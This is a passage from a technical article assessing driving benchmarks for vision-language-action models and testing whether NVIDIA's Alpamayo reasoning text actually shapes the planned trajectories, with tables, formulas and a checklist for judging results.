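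KITScenes LongTail also compares each path with three references. A path that matches the expert's scores 10, one that makes the same manoeuvre at the wrong speed scores 7, and a reasonable one that ignores the instruction scores 4. A path that leaves the road scores 1, and one that crashes scores 0. Paths in the top three groups lose up to 2 points if they are jerky or winding. A path that matches none of the references scores 3.5, minus any such deduction.

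nuReasoning uses a formula:

score = 100 × C × D × (0.3P + 0.2S + 0.5H)

C is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits a road user. D is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and 0 otherwise. P is progress relative to the recorded driver, and S is smoothness. H falls from 1 to 0 as the distance between the path's end point and the recorded driver's end point grows from 1 to 8 metres.

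Such a formula can give a sensible alternative a low score. Suppose a van blocks the lane and the recorded driver goes round it. A model that stops smoothly behind the van, after covering a fifth of the driver's distance, has C = D = S = 1, P = 0.2 and H = 0, so it scores 26 out of 100. Waymo's three rated paths reduce this problem if one of them is a stop.

### The best results and the human references

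| Benchmark | Weaker systems | Best published score | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E, 4 to 10 | 7.31 without cameras; 7.54 for a small camera network | 8.135 | 8.10 for the recorded driver |
| KITScenes LongTail, 0 to 10 | 3.29 for UniAD | 5.06 for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 | 10 for the expert's path, by definition |
| nuReasoning, 0 to 100 | 55.7 for UniAD | 73.1 for Huang and colleagues' nuVLA | None; the recorded path would score close to 100 by construction |

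*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) holds the WOD-E2E record, having overtaken *DriveMA* (2026), which scored 8.079. The record is slightly above the 8.10 that Nguyen and colleagues reported for the recorded driver, but this doesn't mean that the model drives better than a person. Waymo withholds what happened next in the test scenes, so the driver's score presumably comes from the validation scenes. Scores can differ between the two sets: the model in *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) scored 7.96 on validation scenes and 7.74 on test scenes. Waymo's software also drove some of the recorded segments, so the "driver" was not always human.

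The top systems' scores differ little. The two leading systems are about 0.05 apart, which is roughly the standard error of an average over 1,505 scenes if scores for single scenes have a standard deviation of about 2.

The choice of frame may partly explain why a network without cameras can score 7.31 even on scenes meant to be hard. According to Xu and colleagues, labellers select a frame in which the car has already begun to respond, for example by braking. A model that continues the car's recent motion may then get the right answer without detecting the hazard.

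Most reasoning models average around 4 on KITScenes LongTail. Even for Alpamayo 2, however, the median is 3.5, the score given to a path that matches no reference, so the average probably combines good matches with paths of uncertain quality. This is evidence against Wagner and colleagues' conclusion that the typical path is safe but ignores the instruction. They also reduced the expert's driving to coarse commands such as "decelerate slightly" and fed these to a simple model of a car, and the resulting path scored only 5.93. A system could therefore make every decision correctly at that level of detail and still lose 4 points for imprecise execution.

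The nuReasoning record may not last. Motional planned a public challenge from September 2026, with winners due in December.

### Missed object or wrong inference?

One of Waymo's example scenes includes a fallen scooter. If a model's path runs straight into it, the model may have missed the scooter, or it may have detected it and wrongly inferred that the rider would move it out of the way. A WOD-E2E submission contains only the path, and the dataset has no object labels, so a reader can't tell which happened. Separate scores for debris, cut-ins or cyclists show which situations a model handles badly, but they don't show what caused the failures.

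The WOD-E2E frame also has to show the hazard, so the test doesn't cover the caution a driver needs before one appears, such as when a child may be behind a parked van.

KITScenes LongTail provides more information for diagnosing errors. The experts, all self-driving researchers, were asked what they noticed and why the driver steered and changed speed as they did. General-purpose models were prompted for a similar description. If the expert's description includes a closed lane and the model's doesn't, we can suspect a perception error. If both include it and the model still plans to drive on, the inference looks wrong. But a model's description can omit something that influenced its plan or include something it only guessed. The general-purpose models also received just one front-view image, so they could not detect a car overtaking from behind.

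The dataset is better at separating a wrong decision from a badly executed one. A model's stated action and its planned path disagreed in 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. For eight of the ten models, the stated action was usually better. In the scenes where it was better, the error arose after the model had chosen an action, so it was not caused by a missed object or a wrong inference about the scene.

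nuReasoning is the best suited of the three to the question, because it has object labels for the same clips. An engineer could give a model the true objects and see whether its choice improves, as in the substitution experiments in simulation.

### Where models fail on nuReasoning's questions

Huang and colleagues tested models on 16,437 questions. These are some of the harder types, with results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model, before and after training on nuReasoning.

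| Ability | Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Position of an object, within 1 metre | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| Spatial | Distance to an object, within 1 metre plus 5% | 14.4% | 10.0% | 74.9% |
| Motion | Speed of an object, within 1 metre per second plus 5% | 16.1% | 14.5% | 31.5% |
| Forecasting | Time until a conflict, within half a second plus 5% | 6.1% | 7.1% | 16.2% |
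| Forecasting | Path over 5 seconds, average error within 1 metre | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Decision | The driver's manoeuvre, multiple choice | 44.4% | 41.0% | 58.4% |
| Consequences | Risk of another action, multiple choice | 37.7% | 44.7% | 86.5% |

Perception is not solved for general-purpose models working from camera images. On a simple multiple-choice question about the state of a traffic light, Qwen was right only 81.6% of the time before training and 88.7% after. But a robotaxi with lidar measures distance directly, so its mix of errors may be very different.

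After training, Qwen chose the correct relative position of an object 99.6% of the time, but the correct manoeuvre only 58.4% of the time. This gap is weaker evidence for a reasoning bottleneck than it appears, because the position questions mention the object, whereas on the road the model would have to detect it unprompted. Also, only the recorded driver's manoeuvre counted as correct, even though slowing gently may be as good as coming gently to a stop.

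The percentages are also hard to compare. Qwen answered one type of question about future conflicts correctly 99.6% of the time before any training, probably because the same answer is correct for nearly every question of that type. Separate totals don't show whether errors occur in the same scenes. If a model misplaces the important object in 40% of scenes and chooses the wrong manoeuvre in 40%, these could be the same scenes or different ones. The useful figure is the share of wrong decisions among scenes where the model located the relevant objects correctly.

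Two other results suggest that spatial understanding matters about as much as decision-making here. Over three training runs, adding spatial labels raised nuVLA's average planning score by 5.7 points, and adding decision labels instead of spatial ones raised it by 7.0.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the dataset's labels, with access to object positions and the driver's actual future path. Human experts agreed with 76% of its drafts about alternative actions. When tested with camera images and ordinary context, it correctly answered only 38% of the questions about alternatives. The two figures measure different things, and reviewers may be inclined to accept a draft, but the large gap still suggests that much of the difficulty is in extracting facts from the images.

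### Sensible explanations of a misread scene

Huang and colleagues show an example in which a model's explanation of a lane change proposes a plausible action and shares much of the reference's wording, but gives a different main constraint on the car. This can matter a few seconds later. Suppose cones close the lane ahead, but the model attributes the lane change to a slow lorry. Moving left is correct in both cases, but the car may then move back into the closed lane, as it would after passing a lorry.

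Comparing texts is a poor way to catch such mistakes. Wagner and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge answers about driving. It scored 0.98 out of 1 in English and 0.84 in Chinese at recognising different phrasings of the same action, while BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap, scored 0.66 across three languages. But even a model that recognised every paraphrase could not detect whether there were cones in the road unless it also checked the images.

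The reference explanations also have a weakness. Huang and colleagues had Gemini draft them, and told it to treat the recorded path as correct and interpret any conflicting evidence in a way that justified it. If a driver braked for no good reason, the draft would tend to justify the braking anyway. Human reviewers agreed with about 85% of the drafts on decisions before correcting the drafts. The KITScenes experts also knew what the driver had done before they explained it.

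### Other ways the scores mislead

Some tests collect scenes in which a particular system failed. If systems A and B each fail in 100 of 1,000 scenes, with 30 failures in common, then in a test built from A's failures, A fails every time and B fails 30% of the time. A test built from B's failures reverses the ranking, although the two systems fail equally often across the 1,000 scenes.

The apparent cause of the failures also depends on which kind of car they came from. Failures from a camera-only car will include many objects that cameras miss, while those from a robotaxi with several kinds of sensor will probably include more scenes where the hard part is deciding what to do. A reader could mistake the main problem in either collection for the bottleneck in autonomous driving generally.

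Another problem is that some models are trained on the score used to test them. *DriveMA* used Waymo's 479 rated validation scenes for reinforcement learning, with the rater score as the reward. *FROST-Drive* (2026) also trained its model on a version of the score. That model came third on Waymo's leaderboard with 7.86, although its average distance error over 5 seconds was 3.57 metres, against 2.65 for the leader. Distance error is a poor measure, but part of the gain in score may come from learning where the tolerance zones tend to be. Training this way isn't cheating, because Waymo keeps the test ratings hidden.

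Leakage can also be geographical. Huang and colleagues balanced their training and test clips by scenario type and difficulty, but unless they also separated the clips by place and date, the same roadworks could appear in both sets. Waymo reduces this risk by including some cities only in its test set. Familiarity with a dataset does improve scores. nuVLA scored 65.0 on nuReasoning after training on nuReasoning clips, compared with 52.6 after training on NAVSIM.

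Published scores for the same model can also differ. *HERMES* (2026) lists AutoVLA at 6.94 on the WOD-E2E test, while Xu and colleagues list it at 7.56. That difference is about eleven times the gap between the two leading systems.

All three benchmarks are open-loop, and two of the teams checked how much this matters. The supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026) describes simulations in which other vehicles reacted to a car following the rated paths. The path that raters preferred was also the best in simulation in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for the path chosen by distance error. This supports the raters' judgement, but it doesn't test the scores a model gets for paths several metres from a rated one. Wagner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between their score and a closed-loop driving score, so their score accounts for about a third of the variation in closed-loop results.

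### A checklist for judging a result

1. How were the scenes chosen, and could the method have found a hazard that the original car or driver missed?
2. Did every model receive the same cameras and the same history, and could a person have handled the scene with that input?
3. What do a model without cameras and the recorded driver score on exactly these scenes?
4. Would a safe alternative score well, and would a crash score much worse than a harmless detour?
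5. How many scenes ended in a serious failure? An average can rise while this number stays the same.
6. Does the failure disappear when the model gets the true objects, or when someone points out the important one? If it does, the model had probably missed or misread something. If it doesn't, look at the inference and then at how the model turned its decision into a path.
7. Did anyone check the model's explanation against the scene itself, and not only against another text?
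8. Did the developers train on the score, the validation scenes or the same streets?
9. Is the improvement larger than the variation between training runs and between samples of scenes?

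## Adding explicit reasoning and checking that it changes the driving

If a driving system is limited by its reasoning, adding explicit reasoning should reduce failures, most of all in hard scenes. Engineers can test this by training two versions of a model with the same sensors, data and size, and having only one write out its reasoning before the trajectory. The trajectory must also depend on the content of that reasoning. If the car would have driven the same way whatever the text contained, any gain came from something else.

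Suppose at the officer's junction a VLA model writes "the officer is waving us through, so proceed" and plans to go. If an engineer edits the text so that the officer is holding up a palm, the plan should become a stop. If the engineer removes the officer from the camera images, both the text and the plan should change. Editing the colour of the officer's jacket in the text should not change the plan. If the car sets off in every case, it may be going because the cross traffic has stopped.

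### The parts of a reasoning model

*Alpamayo-R1*, the first of NVIDIA's reasoning models for driving, has three main parts. A vision encoder turns each camera image into tokens, lists of numbers that a language model can process like words. A 448 by 280 pixel image becomes 160 tokens. A language model processes these tokens along with the car's recent motion and writes the reasoning. A trajectory decoder then produces 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, which a simple model of vehicle motion converts into positions.

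The decoder works by flow matching. In training, NVIDIA mixes a human driver's sequence of controls, a, with random noise, ε:

aₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

The decoder learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the human's controls. To generate a trajectory, it starts from pure noise at t = 0 and takes ten small steps in the predicted direction. Different starting noise gives different trajectories, so the model can propose several for one scene.

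At every step, the decoder can access the language model's internal results for the whole sequence. This includes the camera images, the car's past motion, the prompt and the reasoning (*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, 2026). The decoder can therefore use the reasoning, but it can also bypass it, because the images and past motion may already contain everything it needs.

### Labels that connect causes to decisions

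A model needs examples of reasoning before it can write its own. NVIDIA found that explanations in earlier datasets were often vague ("be cautious"), included irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, or cited events that happened after the driver acted. NVIDIA labeled 700,000 video segments using a stricter scheme called Chain of Causation. Each label contains at most one speed decision and one steering decision, both chosen from a fixed list, and includes only the causes of those decisions.

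Annotators choose a moment about half a second before the driver reacts. They look for causes in the two seconds before that moment and use the six seconds after it only to identify the decision. This avoids a weakness of Waymo's rare-scene test, in which the car has already begun to respond by the chosen frame. People checked roughly a tenth of the labels, and large models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest.

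The fixed list covers stopping for school buses and at railway crossings, and yielding to emergency vehicles. It has no entry for a police officer directing traffic, but annotators could still record an officer as a cause because the separate list of causes is open-ended.

### Training the text and the trajectory to agree

NVIDIA first trains the model to output trajectories, then fine-tunes it to imitate the labelled reasoning followed by the human driver's path. At this stage nothing penalises a mismatch between the reasoning and the trajectory. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the text describes stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the trajectory stops halfway and never resumes.

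The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs for the same scene, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The score has three components:

- a grade from 0 to 5, in which a larger reasoning model compares the text with the labelled reasoning;
- a consistency reward of 1 if the manoeuvre in the text matches the trajectory and 0 if it doesn't;
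- a trajectory reward for staying close to the human path, avoiding collisions and driving smoothly.

NVIDIA added these rewards one at a time, and reported the error of the model's most likely path.

| Rewards | Path error | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
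| All three | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the reasoning, the text improved a great deal, but the path became slightly less accurate and matched the text less often. Close encounters fell slightly, but the largest drop came from the reward for safe trajectories, which does not depend on the text.

The consistency score can rise because the trajectory follows the text more closely, or because the text better describes a trajectory that the model would have produced anyway, in which case the text does not affect the driving.

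### Gains over versions without reasoning

To measure what reasoning adds, NVIDIA fine-tuned three versions of the same base model on the same clips. One output only a trajectory, another first listed short actions such as "gentle decelerate", and the full version first wrote its causal reasoning. The table gives the average distance over six seconds between the human driver's path and the closest of the model's six proposed paths. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

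| Open-loop test | Trajectory only | Actions first | Reasoning first | Gain from reasoning over trajectory only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes, 0.5B, no route given | 0.971 m | 0.988 m | 0.955 m | 1.6% |
| Ordinary scenes, 3B, no route given | 0.976 m | 0.927 m | 0.908 m | 7.0% |
| Ordinary scenes, 0.5B, route given | 0.834 m | 0.821 m | 0.794 m | 4.8% |
| Hard scenes, 0.5B, route given | 0.994 m | 0.928 m | 0.868 m | 12.7% |

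This is the pattern we would expect if the reasoning claim were true. With the same model and a known route, the gain from reasoning is 4 centimetres in ordinary scenes and nearly 13 in hard ones. Increasing the model from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters cut the error by 5% when it wrote its reasoning before the trajectory, but did not help when it wrote only the trajectory.

However, about half of the gain in hard scenes came from listing the actions. A list such as "gentle decelerate, steer left" commits the model to a manoeuvre without requiring it to infer anything about other people or hidden hazards. Adding the causes reduced the error by a further 6 centimetres, which is a real contribution if training runs differ by less than this. In the first row, listing actions increased the error by nearly 2 centimetres, which suggests that gaps of a centimetre or two mean little.

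Scoring only the closest of six paths also favours a model whose paths vary more. A model that writes a different explanation each time may spread its six paths over more manoeuvres, making one more likely to land near the human driver's. On the road the model has to choose one path, and NVIDIA gives no figure for the trajectory-only version's most likely path.

The closed-loop results are weaker. NVIDIA ran 75 difficult 20-second scenarios in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real drives and renders new camera views when the car leaves the recorded path.

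| Closed-loop test, hard scenes | Trajectory only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Close encounter with another road user | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Kilometres between either event | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| The same, leaving out encounters where the car was not at fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

NVIDIA describes the change in close encounters as a 25% reduction, but in 75 scenarios it amounts to less than one encounter. The drop in scenarios where the car left the road was larger, at about four or five. But staying on the road is mostly a matter of geometry, and the at-fault score barely changed. NVIDIA picked the scenes for their dense interactions, but the other road users followed their recorded paths regardless of what the car did, so the test could not show whether reasoning helps in interactive scenarios.

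An ordinary engineering change affected the at-fault score much more. In a separate comparison, switching from a decoder that produced the trajectory token by token to flow matching raised the score from 0.59 to 1.27.

### Later Alpamayo releases

NVIDIA has released stronger models since, but without reporting the same comparison. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the March 2026 model has a newer language model, reinforcement learning and support for navigation instructions. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes a model from August with a 32-billion-parameter language model and a 2-billion-parameter decoder. NVIDIA compared it with a version of Alpamayo 1.5:

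| Test | Alpamayo 1.5 Nano | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop path error, 1,434 hard samples | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| Reasoning score | 0.414 | 0.433 |
| AlpaSim score, 913 reconstructed scenes | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

The open-loop error fell by half a centimetre, and the closed-loop ranges overlap. Both models write reasoning, so comparing them doesn't measure what reasoning adds. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 on the same reasoning benchmark, higher than either driving model.

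The latest release, from 10 November 2026, is Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter model intended to run in the car. It writes reasoning only when needed. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that closed-loop driving improved by 48.9% over the best earlier checkpoint after adding reinforcement learning in simulation, where the model trains on the consequences of its own driving.

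### EMMA and other systems

Waymo's EMMA (2024) is an early example of the approach. *Alpamayo-R1* describes it as one of several attempts to use a single large multimodal model for both scene understanding and trajectory prediction. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA survey of 171 papers, places it among models that describe the scene, the important objects and the decision in words before producing an action. Waymo's more recent dual system gives language a smaller role.

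Tang and colleagues also list results for newer systems, but few of these results isolate the effect of reasoning. AutoDrive-R², which criticises and revises its own reasoning, has an average error of 0.19 metres on nuScenes, compared with 1.45 metres for its base model. However, on nuScenes the model may have learned mainly to extend the car's past motion.

ORION describes the scene and gives a causal explanation before it outputs a trajectory. It completes 54.6% of the routes in the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. TFv6, the sensor-based student that Nguyen and colleagues trained by imitation, completes 86.8% without writing any reasoning. The two systems had different training data, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning, but TFv6 shows that a system can do well on these short routes without written reasoning.

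OneVL comes closer to a controlled comparison. It replaces written reasoning with six internal vectors trained to carry information about the scene and the reasoning. It scored 88.84 on NAVSIM, compared with 88.29 for a version with written reasoning. The model therefore doesn't need to write out its reasoning to get whatever benefit the reasoning provides on this benchmark.

### A test of whether plans follow the reasoning

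Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) asked whether trained models use their reasoning at all in *More Than Meets the Eye?*. They built about 50,000 examples from nuPlan recordings. Each example contained camera images, written reasoning, and text giving the car's current motion, past path and navigation goal, kept separate so that they could remove any of them. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning with access to the true objects in the scene and the path the human driver took.

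They then trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tested them on 200 scenarios from each of nuPlan's 14 types. These are the scores out of 100 over three seconds. In the closed-loop test, other vehicles did not react.

| Given to the model | Writes reasoning | Open-loop | Closed-loop | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and motion text | Yes | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.15% |
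| Images and motion text | No | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| Motion text only | No | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.45% |
| Images, motion text without past path | Yes | 82.8 | 87.9 | 5.09% |
| Images only | Yes | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.58% |

Adding reasoning had no visible effect on the driving scores. Removing the images had no visible effect either, so the model could drive without them for three seconds by continuing its recent motion. Collisions were slightly rarer with reasoning, but if the percentages are shares of the 2,800 scenarios, the difference is 60 collisions with reasoning and 71 without, which could easily be chance. Another model, LLaVA, collided more often with images and reasoning (3.05%) than when driving blind (2.09%).

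Next, they tested the finished reasoning model with its camera images replaced by images from a contradictory scene, and its closed-loop score went from 92.4 to 92.3. They then restored the images and replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The score was 92.2, whereas a model that followed the wrong decision would have scored far lower.

Another experiment gave the model a false sideways velocity equal to a fraction δ of its forward speed v. If the plan followed the false information exactly, its end point would move by δ × v × T over a planning time T. The measure of reliance is therefore

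RID = (distance the end point moved) / (δ × v × T)

A value of 0 means that the false velocity had no effect on the plan, and 1 means that the plan moved exactly as far as the false velocity implied. At δ = 0.1 the average was 2.17, so the plan moved more than twice that far. Song and colleagues also mirrored the sideways part of the car's past path, for example to turn a merge from the left into one from the right. In every sample they inspected, the text still supported the correct direction, but the trajectory went the other way.

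Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and not a cause of the plan. This is well supported for these models, but it is less clear how far the result extends to hard scenes. A blind model scores above 92 on this test, so even perfect reasoning could have improved the score only a little. The main comparison also lacks a model trained on images alone without reasoning, which would show whether reasoning helps when the model can't use its past motion. It is also reasonable for a planner to rely on its own speed reading most of the time, since that reading is usually accurate in a real car.

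Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which did not connect the plan to the reasoning. But their rewards covered only position, speed and answer format, not agreement between the text and the plan, which NVIDIA's consistency reward covers. Alpamayo is therefore a more demanding test of their hypothesis.

### Conflicting results for Alpamayo

Two later studies of Alpamayo have conflicting results. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted contradictory reasoning for the same scene, prescribing emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The trajectories were nearly identical whenever the model had images or its past motion. For Alpamayo 1.5, the inserted text had no measurable influence in any configuration, and the study calls the reasoning "functionally decorative". Another model, OpenREAD, responded slightly to the text, but only when it had no images.

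*ReactBench-AD* (2026), which tests reactions to imminent hazards, found that removing the reasoning clearly changed the trajectories of both Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2. The change was 0.33 metres (38%) smaller for Alpamayo 2, which implies average shifts of about 0.87 metres for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.54 metres for Alpamayo 2. New random noise in the decoder changed both models' trajectories equally, so the smaller shift was not simply because Alpamayo 2 is steadier in general. Alpamayo 2 depends less on its reasoning text, even though its Super version has the better closed-loop score.

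*ReactBench-AD* hid both the reasoning text and the special tokens that follow it from the decoder. It hid the tokens because the model computes them after the text, so they can carry information from it. A test that removes only the text may therefore not remove all of its influence.

The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. At 10 metres per second, changing the planned speed by 3% moves the path by an average of 0.9 metres over six seconds. Removing the text could therefore shift the trajectory by 0.87 metres without changing the manoeuvre. The text may affect details such as how firmly the car brakes, while the images and past motion determine whether it brakes at all. The average shift could also be small even if the manoeuvre changed completely in a few scenes.

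These interventions may also give misleading results. If a decoder always had reasoning text during training, removing the text gives it an unfamiliar input, which may be enough to shift its trajectory. An instruction to brake hard on an empty road is just as unfamiliar, and ignoring it may be sensible. Tang and colleagues therefore ask that altered text remain plausible for the scene, and that researchers judge the result by the manoeuvre rather than by exact positions. They add that irrelevant edits should leave the action unchanged.

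Editing the scene avoids some of these problems. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) proposes removing from the images the object named in the reasoning, then having the model write new reasoning and plan again. If the model writes that it is slowing down for a parked van, but the car slows just as much with the van removed, the van was not the real cause. The study pairs this with a direct test that changes the meaning of the reasoning text.

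Text can also influence an action even if its argument has no effect. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports that corrupting object names in the reasoning of a robot model that handles objects affected its actions, but corrupting the order of the steps or the spatial terms made little difference. If driving models behave the same way, the word "pedestrian" may draw the decoder's attention to a person in the image, while the sentence explaining why that person might cross has no effect.

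### Should the car follow its reasoning?

A close link between text and trajectory is useful only if the text is right. *Alpamayo-R1* includes a case in which the model, before reinforcement learning, missed construction barriers and described the scene as ordinary driving. A decoder that followed this description would have no basis for steering around the barriers, while one that relied on the images might still avoid them.

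On KITScenes LongTail, though, most models' stated actions were usually better than the planned paths that contradicted them, so following the written reasoning would often have improved the driving.

How much a model should trust its reasoning may vary from moment to moment. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* adjusts a guidance weight step by step as Alpamayo 1.5 plans. On 358 held-out Waymo scenes, this scored about 8.30, compared with 8.21 for a fixed weight of 0.5 and 8.14 for 0.25. The gains are small, but they suggest that no single weight suits every scene.

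### Other explanations for a gain

When a reasoning model drives better than a version without reasoning, the content of its reasoning text may not be the cause. There are at least three other possible causes.

The reasoning labels are extra supervision. A human trajectory shows only that the driver slowed down, while a label adds that a cyclist was the reason. Learning to predict the label may teach the network to detect cyclists better, and it would keep this ability even if it stopped writing out its reasoning. NVIDIA gave its three versions the same clips but different information about them. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be most useful during training, for models that later act without it. Huang and colleagues' work on nuVLA is consistent with this, since labels about spatial relationships improved its planning almost as much as labels about decisions.

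Writing out an explanation could also help by giving the model more computation. The model runs once for every token it generates, so a 40-token explanation adds 40 passes before the decoder starts, which could help even if the words were meaningless. The version of Alpamayo-R1 that listed actions also had extra passes but did worse than the full version. This is some evidence that the benefit doesn't come from extra computation alone, unless the lists were shorter than the full version's reasoning.

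Finally, a reasoning model may drive better because it is built on a better pretrained language model. This can't explain the gains in the Alpamayo-R1 table, where all the versions within a row started from the same base model. It could explain much of the progress between releases, because NVIDIA changed the language model, the model size and the training together.

Three experiments would separate the explanations:

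| Source of the gain | Train on the reasoning labels but output only a trajectory | Train with meaningless filler in place of reasoning | Swap in a different, plausible decision during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the text | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Manoeuvre changes |
| Extra supervision | Gain remains | Gain disappears | No change |
| Extra computation | Gain disappears | Gain remains | No change |
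| Better pretrained model | Gain remains | Gain remains | No change |

Both the training labels and the text itself could contribute to the gain. If training on the labels alone preserved 9 of the 13 centimetres that Alpamayo-R1 gained in hard scenes, the text would account for at most 4. An engineer could then run the car without generating the text and keep most of the benefit.

None of these results would prove that a model doesn't reason, since a network may infer that a child could follow a ball without writing it down. Decorative text would mean only that the model doesn't reach its decisions through explicit reasoning. The blind models in Song and colleagues' test, however, cannot infer anything from the scene because they never receive it.

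### Traffic rules and social negotiation

The arguments for reasoning rely heavily on traffic rules and negotiation with other people, but the experiments on added reasoning provide little evidence about either. Yu and colleagues list regulatory compliance and the "Social Game" among their seven open challenges. Tang and colleagues include categories for methods that use traffic rules or negotiation. Their example for rules is LeAD, which feeds traffic law and map information into its planning and has a driving score of 72 in CARLA. For negotiation they cite CoLMDriver, in which vehicles exchange messages in ordinary language. It scores 88.5 on a set of interactive CARLA scenarios, but human drivers negotiate by edging forward, slowing down or waving rather than by sending messages.

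The usual tests would miss much of this ability. Tang and colleagues compare 13 systems chosen to represent the field, and only four have closed-loop results in the comparison. They also note that closed-loop benchmarks rarely check whether the reasoning is faithful, and that planning benchmarks rarely examine the reasoning at all. A suitable test for the school bus case would include other traffic that reacts to the car and a bus whose signals the engineer can switch on and off. The reasoning version would pass if it stayed stopped for the signals more often than its trajectory-only twin and set off once the engineer turned them off.

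## Fitting reasoning into the time a vehicle has

A driving model may produce the right action too late. At 30 mph a car travels 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second and 13 metres in a full second. At 65 mph it travels 2.9 and 29 metres.

How much a delay matters depends on how early the car can detect whatever it has to respond to. If the car is travelling at speed v, brakes at rate a and detects the hazard at distance D, it has to begin braking with v²/2a metres to spare. The time left for deciding is

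t = (D − v²/2a) / v

The distances in this table are invented. Hard braking is 7 metres per second squared, and gentle braking is 3.

| Situation | Speed | Detected at | Braking | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child steps out | 30 mph | 15 m | Hard | 0.16 s |
| Load falls from a lorry | 65 mph | 80 m | Hard | 0.7 s |
| Sign for a closed lane | 65 mph | 200 m | Gentle | 2.0 s |
| Sign for a closed lane | 30 mph | 200 m | Gentle | 12.7 s |

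The car must react to the child immediately, whatever her reason for running out. A closure sign gives it seconds to respond, so a slow model could probably have read the ramp signs that Waymo's cars drove past in Phoenix in time. At the officer's junction the car is already stopped, and its reasoning time is limited only by how long the drivers behind it will wait.

Slow reasoning can also help with fast events if it happens beforehand. A car might spend ten seconds working out that children may be hidden outside a school, and slow to 20 mph. If a child then steps out 15 metres ahead, the car has 1.0 second to respond instead of 0.16.

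Yu and colleagues list the conflict between responsiveness and reasoning as one of their seven challenges. They identify three sources of delay: the large model's own computation, the network if the model runs outside the car, and the load that high-resolution sensor data puts on the onboard computer. They add that a car may need to react quickly and reason at the same time, for example if an obstacle appears while it is negotiating a merge.

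An engineer can test whether time or ability is the limit by replaying a failed scene with no time limit. If the model chooses correctly in five seconds but the car had only one, a faster computer or an earlier start would have helped. If it still chooses wrongly, speed was not the problem. The time allowed can also change which model performs best. Among Tran and colleagues' forecasters, a different model came first when every model had thirty times as long.

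### Ways to save time, and what they cost

For each token a language model writes, the computer has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes. If a chip reads 250 gigabytes a second (a round number for illustration), each token takes about a quarter of a second and a 40-token explanation takes about 10 seconds. At 65 mph the car covers about 300 metres in that time. A model with 2 billion parameters would write the same explanation in 0.64 seconds, or 19 metres of travel.

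One solution is to pair a fast driving system with a slower reasoning system. The fast system steers and brakes many times a second, and the slow one sends it advice when ready. But the advice is already old when it arrives. If the slow system starts on a new image every second and takes a second to finish, the fast system may be acting on advice from an image up to two seconds old, taken 27 metres back at 30 mph. Such advice is still good enough for a lane closure ahead, but it is useless when a cyclist is about to swerve. The fast system also has to act sensibly while it waits, because a car that keeps its speed until the advice arrives may have no room left to follow it.

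Engineers can also shorten the written reasoning or have the model reason in internal vectors instead. OneVL did slightly better on NAVSIM with six internal vectors than with written reasoning, and a model can process a few vectors much faster than it can write a paragraph. But an investigator can't read the vectors after a crash, and a shorter text may leave out a fact that should have changed the plan.

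Reasoning only in unusual scenes saves computation during routine driving, but a fast trigger has to decide which scenes are unusual. Suppose 1 scene in 1,000 needs reasoning, and the trigger catches 95% of those but also fires in 2% of the rest. In 100,000 scenes, it will fire about 2,100 times, 95 of them usefully, and miss 5 scenes that needed reasoning. Reasoning then runs in only about 2% of scenes, but the car's computer must still be powerful enough to run it, and those scenes are where a delay is most likely to matter.

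The remaining option is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher" model. The student runs faster but has less capacity, and it is most likely to perform worse than the teacher in situations that were rare in the training examples, which are the situations reasoning was supposed to help with.

### NVIDIA's onboard model

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models use several of these methods. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a summary of the platform written before the onboard version came out, describes the models as cloud-based teachers that developers can distil into compact students for the car. DataNorth's *NVIDIA releases Alpamayo 2 Super for autonomous driving* reports that the largest model only just fits on a data-centre processor.

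| | Alpamayo 2 Super | Alpamayo 2 Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Size | 32-billion-parameter language model, 2-billion-parameter decoder | 2-billion-parameter model |
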